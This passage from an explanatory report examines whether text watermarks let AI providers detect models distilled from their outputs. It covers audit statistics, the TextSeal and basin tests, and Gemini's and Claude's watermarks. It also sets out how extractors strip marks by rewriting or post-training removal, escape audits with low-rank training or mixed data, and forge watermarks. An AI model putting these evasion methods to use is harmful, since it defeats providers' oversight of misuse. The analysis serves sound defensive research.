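The links between accounts that a monitor needs also strengthen the watermark test, because they help the provider identify which stored transcripts the extractor used. With 5 per cent of the training text marked and the student's weights available, Sander and colleagues varied the share of the provider's stored text that the extractor had used. The p-value averaged about 10⁻⁶ when that share was 0.1 per cent, 10⁻¹⁶ at 5 per cent and below 10⁻³⁰ at 10 per cent. A provider that stores everyone's conversations and cannot tell which are the extractor's is near the weak end of this range, but its evidence gets stronger as it links accounts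 to the campaign. A provider that has promised not to keep its customers' text has to test on new text instead, which still works but gives weaker evidence.

Several other conditions affect how much of the mark a student inherits:

- The width of the window matters most. In a separate test with API access and fully marked training text, 30,000 scored tokens gave a p-value of about 10⁻⁴⁴ for a window of one token, 10⁻¹⁰ for two and only 0.04 for four. The teacher's own text was about equally easy to recognise in all three cases. Long windows rarely recur, so the student has less chance to learn each habit and the provider has less chance to test it.
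- Harder training leaves a stronger mark. With fully marked text and 10,000 scored tokens, the p-value was about 10⁻²¹ after one pass through the data and 10⁻³⁵ after four. A cheaper method that trains only a small set of added weights gave 10⁻¹¹, against 10⁻³² for ordinary training.
- The subject has to be right. A student trained on marked English gave a p-value below 10⁻⁵⁰ when Sander and colleagues tested it in English, but between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻² in four other languages. A provider that does not know what the extractor copied can run several tests and combine the p-values.

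Further training on other material only partly removes the mark from the student. After a student trained on 10 per cent marked text had a second round of training on human-written text, the watermark test still gave a p-value of about 10⁻⁸, compared with 10⁻¹⁵ before.

Sander and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds of 1, 5 and 10 per cent would differ for another watermark or training method. Their p-values are averages over different pieces of test text. They did not train several students for each condition because of the cost, so the results do not show how much students trained under the same condition might differ. Because the total amount of text was fixed, the experiment cannot separate the effect of the share of marked text from the effect of its quantity. For example, an extractor who trains only on 1,000 marked answers uses as much marked text as in the 1 per cent case,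 but all of the training text is marked.

### How long an audit has to be

Suppose half the vocabulary is green and the student chooses green tokens with probability ½ + b. After N scored tokens, the expected value of z is 2b√N. A p-value of 0.001 corresponds to a z of 3.09, so on average the provider reaches it when

N = (3.09 / 2b)²

If a student produces green tokens 51 per cent of the time, b = 0.01 and N is 154.5², or about 24,000 tokens. At 50.1 per cent, the bias is a tenth as large and the audit has to be 100 times as long. These lengths give the provider only an even chance of reaching the threshold, because the green count varies. The last column gives the length needed for a 90 per cent chance.

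| Green choices | Tokens for an even chance | Tokens for a 90% chance |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 60% | 240 | 470 |
| 51% | 24,000 | 48,000 |
| 50.1% | 2.4 million | 4.8 million |
| 50.01% | 240 million | 480 million |

A small extraction lowers the green share mainly because the student learns to prefer green tokens after fewer windows. Suppose the student chooses green 60 per cent of the time after windows that occurred in its marked training text, and 50 per cent of the time after all others. If one in ten scored windows occurred in that text, the overall green share is 51 per cent. If the extractor collected so much less text that only one in 100 did, the share is 50.1 per cent.

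This also explains why transcripts are so valuable. If the provider knows which windows the student trained on, it can score those alone, and 240 tokens are enough. Without that knowledge it needs 24,000 tokens, of which about 2,400 follow the right windows and the rest add only noise.

A longer audit cannot always make up for a small extraction, because the provider cannot count the same context twice and may run out of new ones. When 1 per cent of the training text was marked, Sander and colleagues could score only 75,000 tokens from the student's answers to all the extractor's own prompts. That many tokens would give a p-value of about 0.00000002 for a student that chooses green 51 per cent of the time. At 50.1 per cent the p-value would be about 0.3, which is no evidence. The provider could continue the audit with newly generated text, but fewer of that text's contexts would match the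 student's training.

Long audits also magnify any error in the assumed chance rate. Some sequences of words are much more common than others, and a key may colour many of the common ones green. If innocent models chose green 50.1 per cent of the time under that key, an audit of 2.4 million tokens would give about half of them a p-value below 0.001. Fernandez, Sander and colleagues (2025), in *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?*, encountered this problem when testing texts. For each method they tried 50 keys on unmarked text, kept the one whose p-values were closest to what chance would produce, and checked the result on 1.5 million Wikipedia documents. A provider has to test its keys this way before it starts marking its answers, because it cannot change the key in text that an extractor has already collected.

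### Two thousand reasoning traces

*TextSeal*, which Meta's researchers published in May 2026, tests radioactivity on the kind of text that recent campaigns targeted. Its watermark builds on Gumbel-max, which Scott Aaronson proposed in 2022. The key gives each possible token a secret number R between 0 and 1, and the model writes the token with the highest value of R^(1/p), where p is the token's probability. If two tokens each have a probability of ½ and their numbers are 0.6 and 0.8, the values are 0.36 and 0.64, so the model writes the second token. Over many contexts, each token still appears as often as it would without the watermark. However, the model always gives the same answer to the same prompt. TextSeal restores some variety by switching at random between two keys.

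The teacher was a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek R1, and the student was Qwen2.5-3B. The teacher generated a trace for each of 5,000 mathematics problems. Sander, Chang and colleagues then selected traces much as Muennighoff and colleagues did for s1, but kept only those with correct answers. They repeated the experiment with three watermarks and with none. The scores are for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

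| Watermark in the traces | Traces kept | Student's score (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Student before training | – | 64.5 |
| None | 2,400 | 75.5 |
| SynthID-Text | 2,408 | 75.2 |
| Gumbel-max | 1,991 | 78.8 |
| TextSeal | 2,352 | 79.9 |

The students learned about as much from marked traces as from unmarked ones. The differences among the trained students are probably mostly due to chance, because their ranking changed when all four trained on exactly 1,991 traces. In that comparison, the student trained on Gumbel-max traces came last with 77.7 per cent, while the student trained on unmarked traces scored 78.8 per cent.

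All three marks passed to the students. Sander, Chang and colleagues used reading mode and scored between 1.4 and 2.2 million tokens for each method. TextSeal's p-value was 2.1 × 10⁻⁸⁴ when all tokens counted equally, and 3.7 × 10⁻¹¹⁰ when tokens counted more at points where several next tokens were plausible. TextSeal's lead over Gumbel-max came from keeping more traces. With equal amounts of training text, Gumbel-max left the stronger mark.

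A very slight bias towards green tokens would account for these p-values, so they do not show that the students absorbed the watermark thoroughly. In the half-green example, a student that chose green between 50.7 and 50.8 per cent of the time would give a p-value of 2.1 × 10⁻⁸⁴ in an audit of this length. With 20,000 scored tokens, the same bias would give a p-value of about 0.02.

The experiment favoured the provider in almost every respect. The provider had the student's weights and the exact traces the student was trained on, and every trace was watermarked. We can't infer from the result how well the test would work on a closed model, or on a student trained on a mix of the traces and other text.

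It is still the best evidence that a watermark can expose an extraction with few queries, if the answers are long. The 1,991 traces contained about 15 million characters, or very roughly four million tokens, which is as much text as 27,000 of the short pairs in the 2024 experiment. An extractor who needs only 1,000 traces may therefore easily escape a monitor and still collect a great deal of marked text. Commercial providers usually hide their traces, though, and an extractor who sees only answers and short summaries gets much less text per query.

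### Watermarks in Gemini and Claude

Google has used SynthID-Text in Gemini since 2024. According to Anthropic, Google DeepMind first watermarked the answers to part of Gemini's live traffic and found no significant difference between watermarked and unwatermarked answers in how often users gave a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down.

Anthropic announced its own watermark on a help page on 10 August 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic to start watermarking Claude-generated text, images* (2026). Four days later it explained that the method is a version of SynthID-Text. Moon's (2026) *Anthropic is watermarking text generated by Claude to comply with EU law* gives the reason in its title. Since 2 August, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required providers to mark AI-generated content where this is technically feasible. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Explains How Claude's New Text Watermark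 Works & Flags Its Limitations* puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. About 190 organisations have signed the accompanying code of practice. In *Anthropic Is Now Watermarking Claude's Text*, the law firm Barnes & Thornburg takes the quiet announcement as a sign that the watermark is a compliance measure and not a new feature.

Some features of Anthropic's text watermark would suit a defence against distillation, although Anthropic does not present it as one. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* says that the mark covers the text of supported models in every product, including the API and the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Barnes & Thornburg note that customers cannot turn it off. An extractor therefore collects the same pattern whichever accounts it uses. Anthropic also says that the mark contains nothing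 about the user or the organisation. Detecting the mark in a student model would therefore show that Claude's text went into its training, but not which accounts supplied it.

The watermark came too late for the largest known campaigns. Alibaba's 151 million exchanges took place between May and July 2026, before Anthropic marked any text, so a student trained on them would not carry the watermark. Anthropic has since extended the watermark to several older models, and by November its list included most of the Claude models on offer. Four of the oldest have only partial support, including Opus 4.6, which Zhipu's employees chose for its weaker safeguards.

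It is also uncertain how radioactive Claude's mark is. Anthropic says the key works with "a few words that come before" but doesn't give the number. In the 2024 experiments, whether the test worked at all depended on whether the window was two tokens or four. A provider that only wants to recognise its own text has little reason to choose a short window. Anthropic has a detector in private preview for regulators, researchers, the media and some business customers, but it checks individual pieces of text. Auditing a student would need a different procedure, with many more tokens and the rules on repeats.

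### Code and exact answers

A watermark can work only where more than one next token is reasonable. Anthropic gives two examples where only one is: "2 + 2 =" and the title of Newton's *Principia*, which has to continue with "Mathematica". Much computer code also leaves little choice, because a different token could break the program. Anthropic says code therefore generally carries less of the mark than other text, although the wording of comments and other arbitrary choices can carry some.

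In the one-round tournament, the key affects the result only when the two candidates differ, so the evidence is weaker when the next token is more predictable. If one token has a 98 per cent probability, two draws differ about 4 per cent of the time, and the share of 1s rises from 50 to just 51 per cent. The provider would need about 25,000 such tokens to reach a p-value of 0.001, compared with about 150 when two words are equally likely. These figures are for the teacher's own output. Detecting the watermark in a student that inherits only part of the bias would take far more tokens.

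Code leaves a model few real choices of token, so Lee, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Who Wrote this Code?*, adapt the green-list scheme to skip near-certain tokens. This avoids damaging the code and keeps those tokens from diluting the count, but it cannot create more choices. When Fernandez and colleagues had models rewrite existing texts with a watermark, most methods worked well on books but poorly on code. Even a watermark that preserves the model's probabilities may make code slightly worse. In the TextSeal tests, the average score on two coding benchmarks fell from 73.6 to 71.2 per cent, mainly because some programs lacked a line they needed to run. Scores varied by as much in repeated runs with other keys, so the drop may be chance.

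This is a serious weakness against the campaigns of 2026, because coding and tool use were among the skills the extractors wanted. A request to a tool has to follow a fixed format, which leaves little choice of wording. The grades that DeepSeek asked Claude to give leave even less. If Claude replies with a number, a student trained on it is exposed to almost none of Claude's wording. Zhipu had Claude clean up reasoning that Zhipu had already captured, and Anthropic says that in lightly edited text the mark can exist only in the corrections.

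Written-out reasoning carries more of the watermark than finished code does, because each step can be phrased in many ways. The requests needed to extract reasoning are also easier to monitor. Finished code is harder to protect by either method, because requests for it look ordinary and the answers contain little of the watermark for a student model to inherit.

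## Testing a suspect model through its API

In the TextSeal experiment, Sander and colleagues had the student's weights and the exact traces it had trained on. If a suspect model's weights are private, the provider has only the model's replies. The 2024 test that counts green tokens in replies works poorly when the window is long. In *Watermark Basins*, Chang and colleagues propose a test that does not need whole windows to recur.

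### A direction that depends on the key

Think of a model's weights as the coordinates of a point, which training moves. Chang and colleagues trained the same base model twice, once on watermarked traces and once on unmarked traces from the same teacher, with the same prompts and settings. If m is the movement in the first case and c the movement in the second, the part of m that clean training does not account for is

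w = m − (m·c / c·c) c

where m·c means multiplying the two movements weight by weight and adding up the products. With only two weights, suppose clean training moves the model by (4, 0) and marked training moves it by (5, 1). Then m·c is 20 and c·c is 16, so the formula subtracts 1.25 × (4, 0) = (5, 0) and leaves w = (0, 1).

They then shifted the marked student's weights along each direction and repeated the weight-based test. A small step along w made the watermark undetectable, but much larger steps along c did not. They call the region where the mark remains detectable a watermark basin, and hypothesize that ordinary further training changes the student's skills without moving its weights out of the basin.

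This map comes from one student and one key. The direction w probably contains more than the watermark, because the two sets of traces also differed in wording by chance, and two students trained on different unmarked traces would end up in different places too. Comparing the direction with other keys, as the test does, gives better evidence that it belongs to this key.

### Ranking the real key among decoys

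The provider cannot measure how a closed student's weights changed, so Chang and colleagues compute every gradient on one small, fixed model, the probe. The gradient of a reply lists the changes to the probe's weights that would make that reply more likely. If the key often leads the teacher to write "large" after "a very", the gradients of the teacher's text will favour that choice, and the gradients of text from a student with the same tendency should point in a similar direction. The provider averages the gradients over all the text, so it does not have to find places where a whole window recurs.

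The test has four steps:

1. The provider briefly trains the probe on about 450 unmarked teacher traces and then fixes its weights.
2. The teacher answers 512 prompts under the real key, and again under each of 999 decoy keys, which the provider generates in the same way but has never used on customers' answers. The provider averages the gradients for each key.
3. It collects answers from 43 ordinary models, finds the 100 directions in which their gradients vary most, and removes these directions from every gradient.
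4. It sends the suspect 1,900 new prompts, averages the gradients of the replies, removes the same 100 directions and compares the result with each key's gradient.

The comparison uses cosine similarity, which is 1 for two lists of numbers that point the same way, 0 for lists at right angles and −1 for opposites. Step 3 is necessary because all the gradients have a lot in common. Suppose the gradients of the suspect and the real key are both (10, 1) and a decoy's is (10, −1), where the first number reflects the mathematics and layout that all the answers share. The suspect's similarity is then 1 to the real key and 0.98 to the decoy, which are hard to tell apart. Removing the first number changes the similarities to 1 and −1.

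The p-value depends only on the real key's rank. If D of the M decoys are at least as similar to the suspect as the real key is, then

p = (1 + D) / (M + 1)

If the suspect never learned from the marked text, the real key behaves like another random key and is equally likely to take any of the M + 1 places. With 999 decoys, it comes first by chance one time in 1,000, so first place gives p = 0.001. If four decoys score higher, p is 0.005. The lowest possible p is 1/(M + 1), so a provider that wants to reach 0.001 needs at least 999 decoys.

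The p-value cannot fall below this floor, however strong the watermark is. To reach a p-value of one in a million, the provider would need 999,999 decoys. Each key takes about 27 minutes on one graphics processor, so 1,000 keys take about 450 hours and a million would take about 450,000 hours. The provider can reuse the keys for every suspect, and each further audit takes only about 1.6 hours plus the time to collect the replies.

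In return, the provider does not have to assume that words in innocent text behave like coin tosses. But the guarantee holds only on average over the keys it might have drawn, and some keys produce more false positives than others. Chang and colleagues tried all 1,000 keys on the 43 ordinary models, each at three sampling settings. At a nominal false-positive rate of 5 per cent, the median key flagged 4.3 per cent of these cases, but the worst flagged 26.2 per cent with a three-token window. If all keys were equally reliable, the worst would exceed 13.5 per cent only about one time in 20. As with the token test, the provider therefore has to check its key in advance, but 129 cases per key are far too few to check a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent.

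In *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection*, Huang, Chaudhuri and Wang (2026) compare keys without generating text for each decoy. They edit a dataset so that 250 secret word pairs, such as "primarily" and "occurs", appear together more often, then look for the same excess in the suspect model's text. Any other 250 pairs could have been the key, so they can calculate how the real key ranks among all possible keys. If 10 per cent of all pairs show an excess, about 25 of the secret pairs should do so by chance. Finding 40 would give a p-value of about 0.002, and some of their p-values were below 10⁻⁸. The method suits the owner of a finished dataset better than a provider answering live queries, because a language model has to edit every text in three rounds.

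### Twelve hundred students

For the main experiment, Chang and colleagues used the teacher from the TextSeal experiment to generate mathematical reasoning traces with the same watermark. For each of three window lengths, they trained 1,200 students, 50 for each of 24 architectures ranging from 135 million to 8.2 billion parameters. Each student was trained on 1,900 marked traces. The table shows the percentage of students that each test flagged.

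| Window | Basin test, 1% false positives | Basin test, 0.1% | Token test, 1% | Token test, 0.1% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| One token | 86 | 79 | 52 | 29 |
| Two tokens | 78 | 66 | 29 | 12 |
| Three tokens | 65 | 45 | 7 | 1.3 |

The basin test mostly missed students that had failed to learn the task. The smallest models solved only 1 or 2 per cent of the GSM8K problems after training, and the test rarely flagged them. Chang and colleagues conclude that an extractor can escape detection only by giving up the skill it was trying to copy, but one of their own architectures is an exception. Students built on Qwen3-8B-Base solved 87 per cent of the problems, yet the test flagged only 24 per cent of them with a three-token window and a 0.1 per cent false-positive rate. It flagged 92 per cent of the students built on the Instruct version, which solved 90 per cent.

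The comparison also used a weak form of the token test. In a smaller trial with a one-token window, Chang and colleagues gave more weight to tokens at points where the teacher had several plausible choices, and the share of students the test flagged at 0.1 per cent rose from 28 to 60 per cent. With a three-token window the share stayed at 2 per cent, so the advantage of the basin test is much clearer for long windows.

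They describe the token test as the only one they know of for this setting, but others also work from text alone. In *Leave No TRACE*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) score only the tokens that are hardest for a helper model to predict. Huang and colleagues compared TRACE with the token test and their own word pairs on 60 student models. At a 5 per cent threshold, the token test detected 10, TRACE 36 and the word pairs 58. Nobody has compared the basin test with TRACE or the word pairs.

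Results also varied with the teacher and the watermark. With a three-token window and a 0.1 per cent threshold, the basin test flagged 30 per cent of students taught by gpt-oss-120B and all of those taught by Llama-3.1-8B. With SynthID-Text, the method used to watermark Gemini's and Claude's output, it flagged 78 per cent of 50 students. Chang and colleagues did not test windows longer than three tokens, and Claude's watermark may use a longer one.

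### Asking the right questions

A provider has to guess which skill the extractor copied. Chang and colleagues used five kinds of question to audit 100 student models trained on mathematics problems from the OpenR1-Math collection. The table shows results at a 1 per cent false-positive rate.

| Audit questions | Flagged, one-token window (%) | Flagged, three-token window (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| OpenR1-Math, new problems | 100 | 83 |
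| MATH, competition problems | 74 | 38 |
| GSM8K, school problems | 14 | 10 |
| Programming | 5 | 4 |
| General conversation | 1 | 1 |

The test lost most of its power even when the questions were merely from the wrong kind of mathematics. A negative result therefore clears a suspect model only for the questions in the audit. For programming, the token test did better than the basin test, flagging 19 per cent of the students with a one-token window.

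The main experiments also gave the provider an advantage it would not normally have, because the audit used the same system prompt, or standing instructions, as the extractor's training data. With a neutral prompt, the share of Qwen2.5-3B students flagged at the strictest threshold, 0.1 per cent, with a three-token window fell from 88 to 45 per cent. Chang and colleagues rightly take the neutral-prompt results as a sign that a new prompt does not by itself defeat the test, but at this threshold the change roughly halved the test's power.

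The audit can be short. With the matching prompt and a 1 per cent threshold, the basin test flagged every student with a one- or two-token window after about 600,000 tokens of replies, or roughly 110 questions at about 5,500 tokens per reply. With a three-token window, the test came within eight percentage points of its best result after the same amount of text. More text never worsened the basin test's results, but the token test peaked after about half a million tokens and then got worse because most of the extra tokens added only noise.

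Temperature, a setting that controls how often a model chooses less likely tokens, also affects the test. At a low temperature, the teacher usually picks the most likely token, so the key has less influence. With a three-token window, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 cut the share of students flagged at 0.1 per cent from 88 to 22 per cent. With a one-token window, the test still flagged 99 per cent.

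### Compression and further training

Companies often compress a model to make it cheaper to run. Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits, and pruning sets the smallest weights to zero. Chang and colleagues applied both to 100 student models. The table is for a three-token window and a 1 per cent false-positive rate.

| Compression | GSM8K score (%) | Flagged (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 70.7 | 95 |
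| 8-bit weights | 70.0 | 99 |
| 10% of weights pruned | 77.3 | 94 |
| 20% pruned | 57.6 | 82 |
| 30% pruned | 28.9 | 26 |
| 4-bit weights, NF4 format | 41.2 | 79 |
| 4-bit weights, integer format | 45.4 | 25 |

The watermark survived in every case where the student kept its skill. The two 4-bit formats damaged these students unusually badly, so the table does not show how well the test would work after 4-bit compression that preserved accuracy. *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (2025) gives some reason for optimism, as it found no visible difference between 8-bit and 4-bit compression for watermarks that owners had trained into their models.

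The mark also remained detectable after reinforcement learning. Chang and colleagues used it to train student models further on mathematics, logic puzzles or following instructions, and the basin test flagged all of them at a 5 per cent threshold. But each trial involved only 10 to 20 students, and reinforcement learning moved their weights between a tenth and a hundredth as far as ordinary further training did. Their GSM8K scores changed by less than three percentage points. A company that relied on reinforcement learning for much of its model's skill would change the weights far more, so the experiment is weak evidence about whether the mark would remain detectable in that model.

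Ordinary training on unmarked examples hid the mark much more effectively. After a second round of training on 1,900 unmarked traces about programming and science, the basin test did no better than chance. After training on 1,206 unmarked traces of multilingual mathematics, it flagged 33 per cent of students with a one-token window and 21 per cent with a three-token window, at a 5 per cent threshold. The students' GSM8K scores rose in both cases. The token test did better with a one-token window, flagging 39 per cent of students after the programming and science traces and 63 per cent after the mathematics traces.

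Chang and colleagues argue that the student stays in the basin even when the watermark can no longer be detected in its text. Their evidence is that a test using the weights and the extractor's own traces still flagged at least 92 per cent of these students at the same threshold. In their appendix, however, they acknowledge that this result shows the students still remember those traces, not that the watermark survives in the weights. On new prompts, the same test's detection rate fell by 41 to 87 percentage points.

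Knowing the training questions may help a provider detect the watermark after further training. Zhang and colleagues tested a student model on the original questions after it had been trained further on a large unmarked dataset. TRACE's p-value rose from 2.2 × 10⁻⁹⁴ to 2.6 × 10⁻³⁶, which is still overwhelming evidence of the watermark. A provider could run this test if it had linked the extractor's accounts and kept their queries.

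How well a mark survives further training may also depend on its content. *Radioactive Feedback* (2026) studies marks in a teacher's grades rather than its text. The teacher slightly favours answers with secretly chosen features. Preferences for particular ways of solving a problem survived further ordinary training better than preferences about the form of an answer, but training aimed at removing the mark cut one such effect to 1.8 percentage points. Such marks might suit the grades that DeepSeek requested from Claude.

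### A student trained on few marked traces

The basin test failed when only a small part of the training data carried the mark. Chang and colleagues kept the total at 1,900 traces and replaced some of the marked ones with unmarked traces from the same teacher. With a three-token window and a 1 per cent threshold, the test did no better than chance when 10 per cent or less of the traces (up to 190) were marked. It flagged more than 90 per cent of students once 75 per cent of the traces (1,425) were marked. The 1,000 traces used to train s1 fall between these two counts.

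A company that trains mainly on its own data and adds a few hundred of a provider's traces would probably pass such an audit without trying to hide anything. Someone who copied s1 and trained only on 1,000 marked traces would be more likely to be caught, but the experiment does not show how much more likely. It changed the number of marked traces and their share of the training data at the same time, so we cannot tell which matters more.

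Huang and colleagues kept 1,000 marked examples and varied only their share of the training data, by adding growing amounts of unmarked text. With 3.3 per cent of the training tokens marked, the median p-value was below 0.05 for all four kinds of student they tried. With 0.7 per cent marked, it was below 0.05 for the two larger ones. The number of marked examples may therefore matter more than their share. But the watermark was of a different kind, and the unmarked text was research abstracts, which may interfere less with a mark in exam questions than other exam questions would.

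Detection also depends on how the extractor trains the student. Chang and colleagues trained an added set of weights instead of updating all of the student's own, and the size of that set depends on a number called the rank. At a rank of 512, their default, the test flagged every student in this trial, while at a rank of 16 it flagged 16 per cent. An extractor might choose a low rank just to save money. The length of training mattered less, since the test still flagged 78 per cent of students after a single pass through the data.

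All the students in these experiments learned mathematics from complete reasoning traces, and none had more than 8.2 billion parameters. Chang and colleagues did not test students trained on visible answers and reasoning invented by a helper model, the method that Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov used against GPT-5.4 mini. The audit scores the first 512 tokens of each reply, where these students begin writing out their reasoning. A commercial suspect that hides its reasoning would show the provider only the final answer, which is shorter and leaves less choice of words.

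## Lost, forged and innocently acquired marks

A watermark test can miss a real copy if the copy's developer removed the mark. It can also flag a model whose developer never queried the teacher, or support a false accusation if the accuser chose the evidence. Before accusing anyone, a provider needs to know how plausible each explanation is.

### Removing the mark

Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?*, tested whether a student model can learn a teacher's skills without inheriting its watermark. They generated 200,000 question-and-answer pairs with the teacher, GLM-4-9b-chat, and trained two small Llama students on them. They marked the text with green lists or with SynthID-Text, using a window of zero, one or two preceding tokens. With a window of zero, the same words are green everywhere.

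The paper tested three ways of removing the mark. Two rewrote the teacher's answers before training, one without any knowledge of the watermark and one with some. The third left the answers unchanged and acted on the student after training. The table shows the median p-values calculated from replies to unrelated prompts by Llama-7b, the larger student.

| Watermark and window | Tokens tested | No removal | Plain rewriting | Informed rewriting | Removal after training |
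|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Green lists, zero | 3,000 | 3 × 10⁻⁸¹ | 0.00001 | 0.80 | 0.012 |
| Green lists, one | 30,000 | 8 × 10⁻⁷⁹ | 0.0000001 | 0.74 | 0.012 |
| Green lists, two | 1 million | 2 × 10⁻²³ | 0.86 | 0.37 | 0.86 |
| SynthID-Text, zero | 3,000 | 1 × 10⁻¹³ | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| SynthID-Text, one | 30,000 | 2 × 10⁻²⁸ | 0.015 | 0.45 | 0.044 |
| SynthID-Text, two | 1 million | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

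Rewriting the text can therefore remove the mark, and plain rewriting is enough unless the mark is strong. The last row had no detected mark to remove, because a student trained on 200,000 answers marked with SynthID-Text showed no sign of the watermark after a million tokens, although the basin test might have found it. Claude's watermark is a version of SynthID-Text with an undisclosed window.

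Pan and colleagues say the third method removes the mark thoroughly, but their figures suggest some of it remained. With green lists and a one-token window, the p-value was 0.099 after 10,000 tokens, 0.034 after 20,000 and 0.012 after 30,000. A small remaining bias would produce this pattern. If the trend continued, the p-value would be about 0.00002 after 100,000 tokens. An extractor could presumably suppress the mark further, though the student might then perform worse.

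Removing the watermark helps an extractor only if the student keeps its new skills. These are the larger student's scores, averaged over the six watermark settings.

| Test | Untrained | Trained, no removal | Plain rewriting | Informed rewriting | Removal after training |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ARC Challenge, science questions (%) | 41.8 | 45.1 | 42.6 | 41.0 | 45.2 |
| TruthfulQA, common misconceptions (%) | 34.1 | 41.5 | 40.1 | 39.4 | 43.4 |
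| MT-Bench, open-ended answers (out of 10) | 2.64 | 4.10 | 3.16 | 2.71 | 4.02 |

On MT-Bench, the student kept about a third of its gain after plain rewriting and 5 per cent after informed rewriting. The paper makes these losses look smaller by reporting them as percentages of the student's whole score, which includes the 2.64 it scored before training. Removal after training kept 94 per cent of the gain. It took 3.6 hours of preparation on eight graphics processors, compared with more than 30 for either kind of rewriting.

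Dipper, the paraphrasing model used in the study, may have caused much of the damage from rewriting. A company with a strong model of its own could probably rewrite the answers with less damage. Pan did this work as an intern at Zhipu, which made the teacher model. Anthropic later accused Zhipu of copying Claude. This suggests that a provider shouldn't count on extractors being unfamiliar with watermark removal, though it isn't evidence that Zhipu has removed anyone's watermark.

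Marks can also weaken when nobody tries to remove them. Pan and colleagues trained a student on equal amounts of text from two teachers, one using green lists and the other SynthID-Text. The p-value rose from 4 × 10⁻²⁸ to 6 × 10⁻⁹ for the green lists, and from 7 × 10⁻¹¹ to 0.003 for SynthID-Text. When both teachers used green lists and each favoured exactly the words the other avoided, the p-value was 0.28. Several of the companies accused in 2026 drew on more than one provider, so their students may carry weaker marks than a single-teacher experiment would predict.

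### Marks in habits, planted phrases and grades

A provider can put the mark in something that rewriting is less likely to change than the wording. In *Asking Back*, Yang, Ghasemian and colleagues (2026) gave a Llama teacher hidden instructions to end its answers with a question about the user's purpose. They then trained 63 students of about a billion parameters each, from three model families, under seven conditions.

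Such a question appeared in 91 per cent of the teacher's answers. The rate in its students' answers was 81 per cent (Gemma), 74 per cent (OLMo) and 41 per cent (Qwen), compared with less than 2 per cent for students of the ordinary teacher. When only 18 per cent of the teacher's answers contained such a question, the students' rates were 16, 32 and 16 per cent. Twenty people who tried the marked teachers rated them within 0.22 points of the unmarked one on a five-point scale. But that study was small, and its main test could rule out only a difference of a full point.

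The low rate among unmarked students makes this test look more reliable than it would be in practice. Yang and colleagues used students that had never been trained as assistants, whereas a commercial suspect would have been. Many assistants end their answers with a question anyway, so a closing question would be poor evidence against such a suspect. The researchers also did not test an extractor who rewrites the teacher's answers. They reworded only the prompts, which still lowered the teacher's own rate from 91 to 60 per cent. They expect that someone who knew about the trailing questions could easily remove them.

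An arbitrary phrase is a more distinctive mark. In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, a second model rewrites the teacher's reasoning and plants a secret association, such as a link between a made-up name and a number, in 10 per cent of the traces. The provider later prompts the suspect model with the name and checks whether it responds with the number.

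With 20 prompts, the test recognised three different students in 99 to 100 per cent of trials, and with five prompts in 55 to 100 per cent. In the same comparison, an ordinary green-list watermark recognised one student in 88 per cent of trials and never recognised the other two. The planted phrase's only false alarms came from one innocent model, which triggered the 20-prompt test in 2 per cent of trials. But each rate comes from 100 trials on a single model, so it is weak evidence of how often other innocent models would trigger the test.

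This mark survived paraphrasing, filtering and a published method for scrubbing statistical watermarks, all of which made the student less accurate. Paraphrasing even made the mark easier to detect. These tests assumed that the extractor copied one teacher and did not know the phrase. Anyone who reads the traces closely can see a planted phrase, so an extractor might find it, and a third party could copy it into other text. The provider also has to show its reasoning and put an irrelevant phrase in one honest answer out of ten. In return, an extraction of 1,000 traces would contain about 100 copies of the phrase.

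Planted phrases are no use when the extractor asks only for grades, as DeepSeek did in some of its requests to Claude. *Radioactive Feedback* addresses this case, in which the student model writes all the answers and the teacher model returns only a score out of 100. The teacher adds or subtracts five points depending on which of two acceptable alternatives a good answer uses. The alternatives can be words, such as "Therefore" and "So", or methods, such as direct counting and inclusion–exclusion.

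When the code covered four such features, the students' preference for the favoured alternatives rose by 7.6 to 15.4 percentage points in nine combinations of student and teacher, while their skills hardly changed. The audit scores each correct answer 1 if it uses the favoured alternative and −1 if it uses the other, scores wrong or unclear answers 0, and averages over all the questions. Eight marked students scored between 0.066 and 0.083, above all 100 innocent reference models for their family. Forty models from other families stayed below the thresholds of 0.0115 and 0.015.

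However, the number of reference models limits how small the p-value can be, as the number of decoy keys does in the basin test. The minimum here is about 0.01, which is too weak for an accusation if the provider tests many suspects. Four features with two alternatives each also allow only 16 codes, so if models' natural preferences were random, one innocent model in 16 would prefer the code's alternative on all four features. The provider can use more features or reference models, but each added feature adds a small distortion to the grades that honest customers receive.

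### Forged marks

An attacker can use a student model that has inherited a watermark to forge that watermark. In *DITTO*, An, Park and colleagues (2025) used watermarked answers to make an unrelated model write text carrying the teacher's watermark. They needed neither the key nor a description of the watermark.

The detectors used to test the forgeries were set to a nominal false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent. On creative writing marked with SynthID-Text, a detector flagged 96 per cent of a Llama teacher's genuine texts and 80 per cent of the forgeries. With green lists, it flagged 70 per cent of the genuine texts. For the forgeries, one of the paper's tables gives 85 per cent and another gives 64. Imitating the marks of models from other families succeeded less often, in 35 to 42 per cent of cases.

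The paper concludes that a watermark no longer proves origin, but its results are mixed. On book reports marked with SynthID-Text, the detector flagged only 8 per cent of one forger's texts and 1 per cent of another's. The detectors also seem to have flagged text too readily. One flagged 9 per cent of unmarked creative writing, 90 times the nominal false-positive rate, so some of the apparent forgeries may have been false alarms.

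An accused developer could argue that the mark in its model came from forged text. This is a weak general excuse, because a forger would first have had to collect thousands of the teacher's real answers. An and colleagues needed that many to learn the mark, and forging worked less well with 4,000 than with 10,000. Forgery matters more for single texts, where one successful attempt is enough to cause a false attribution.

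### Accusers who choose their evidence

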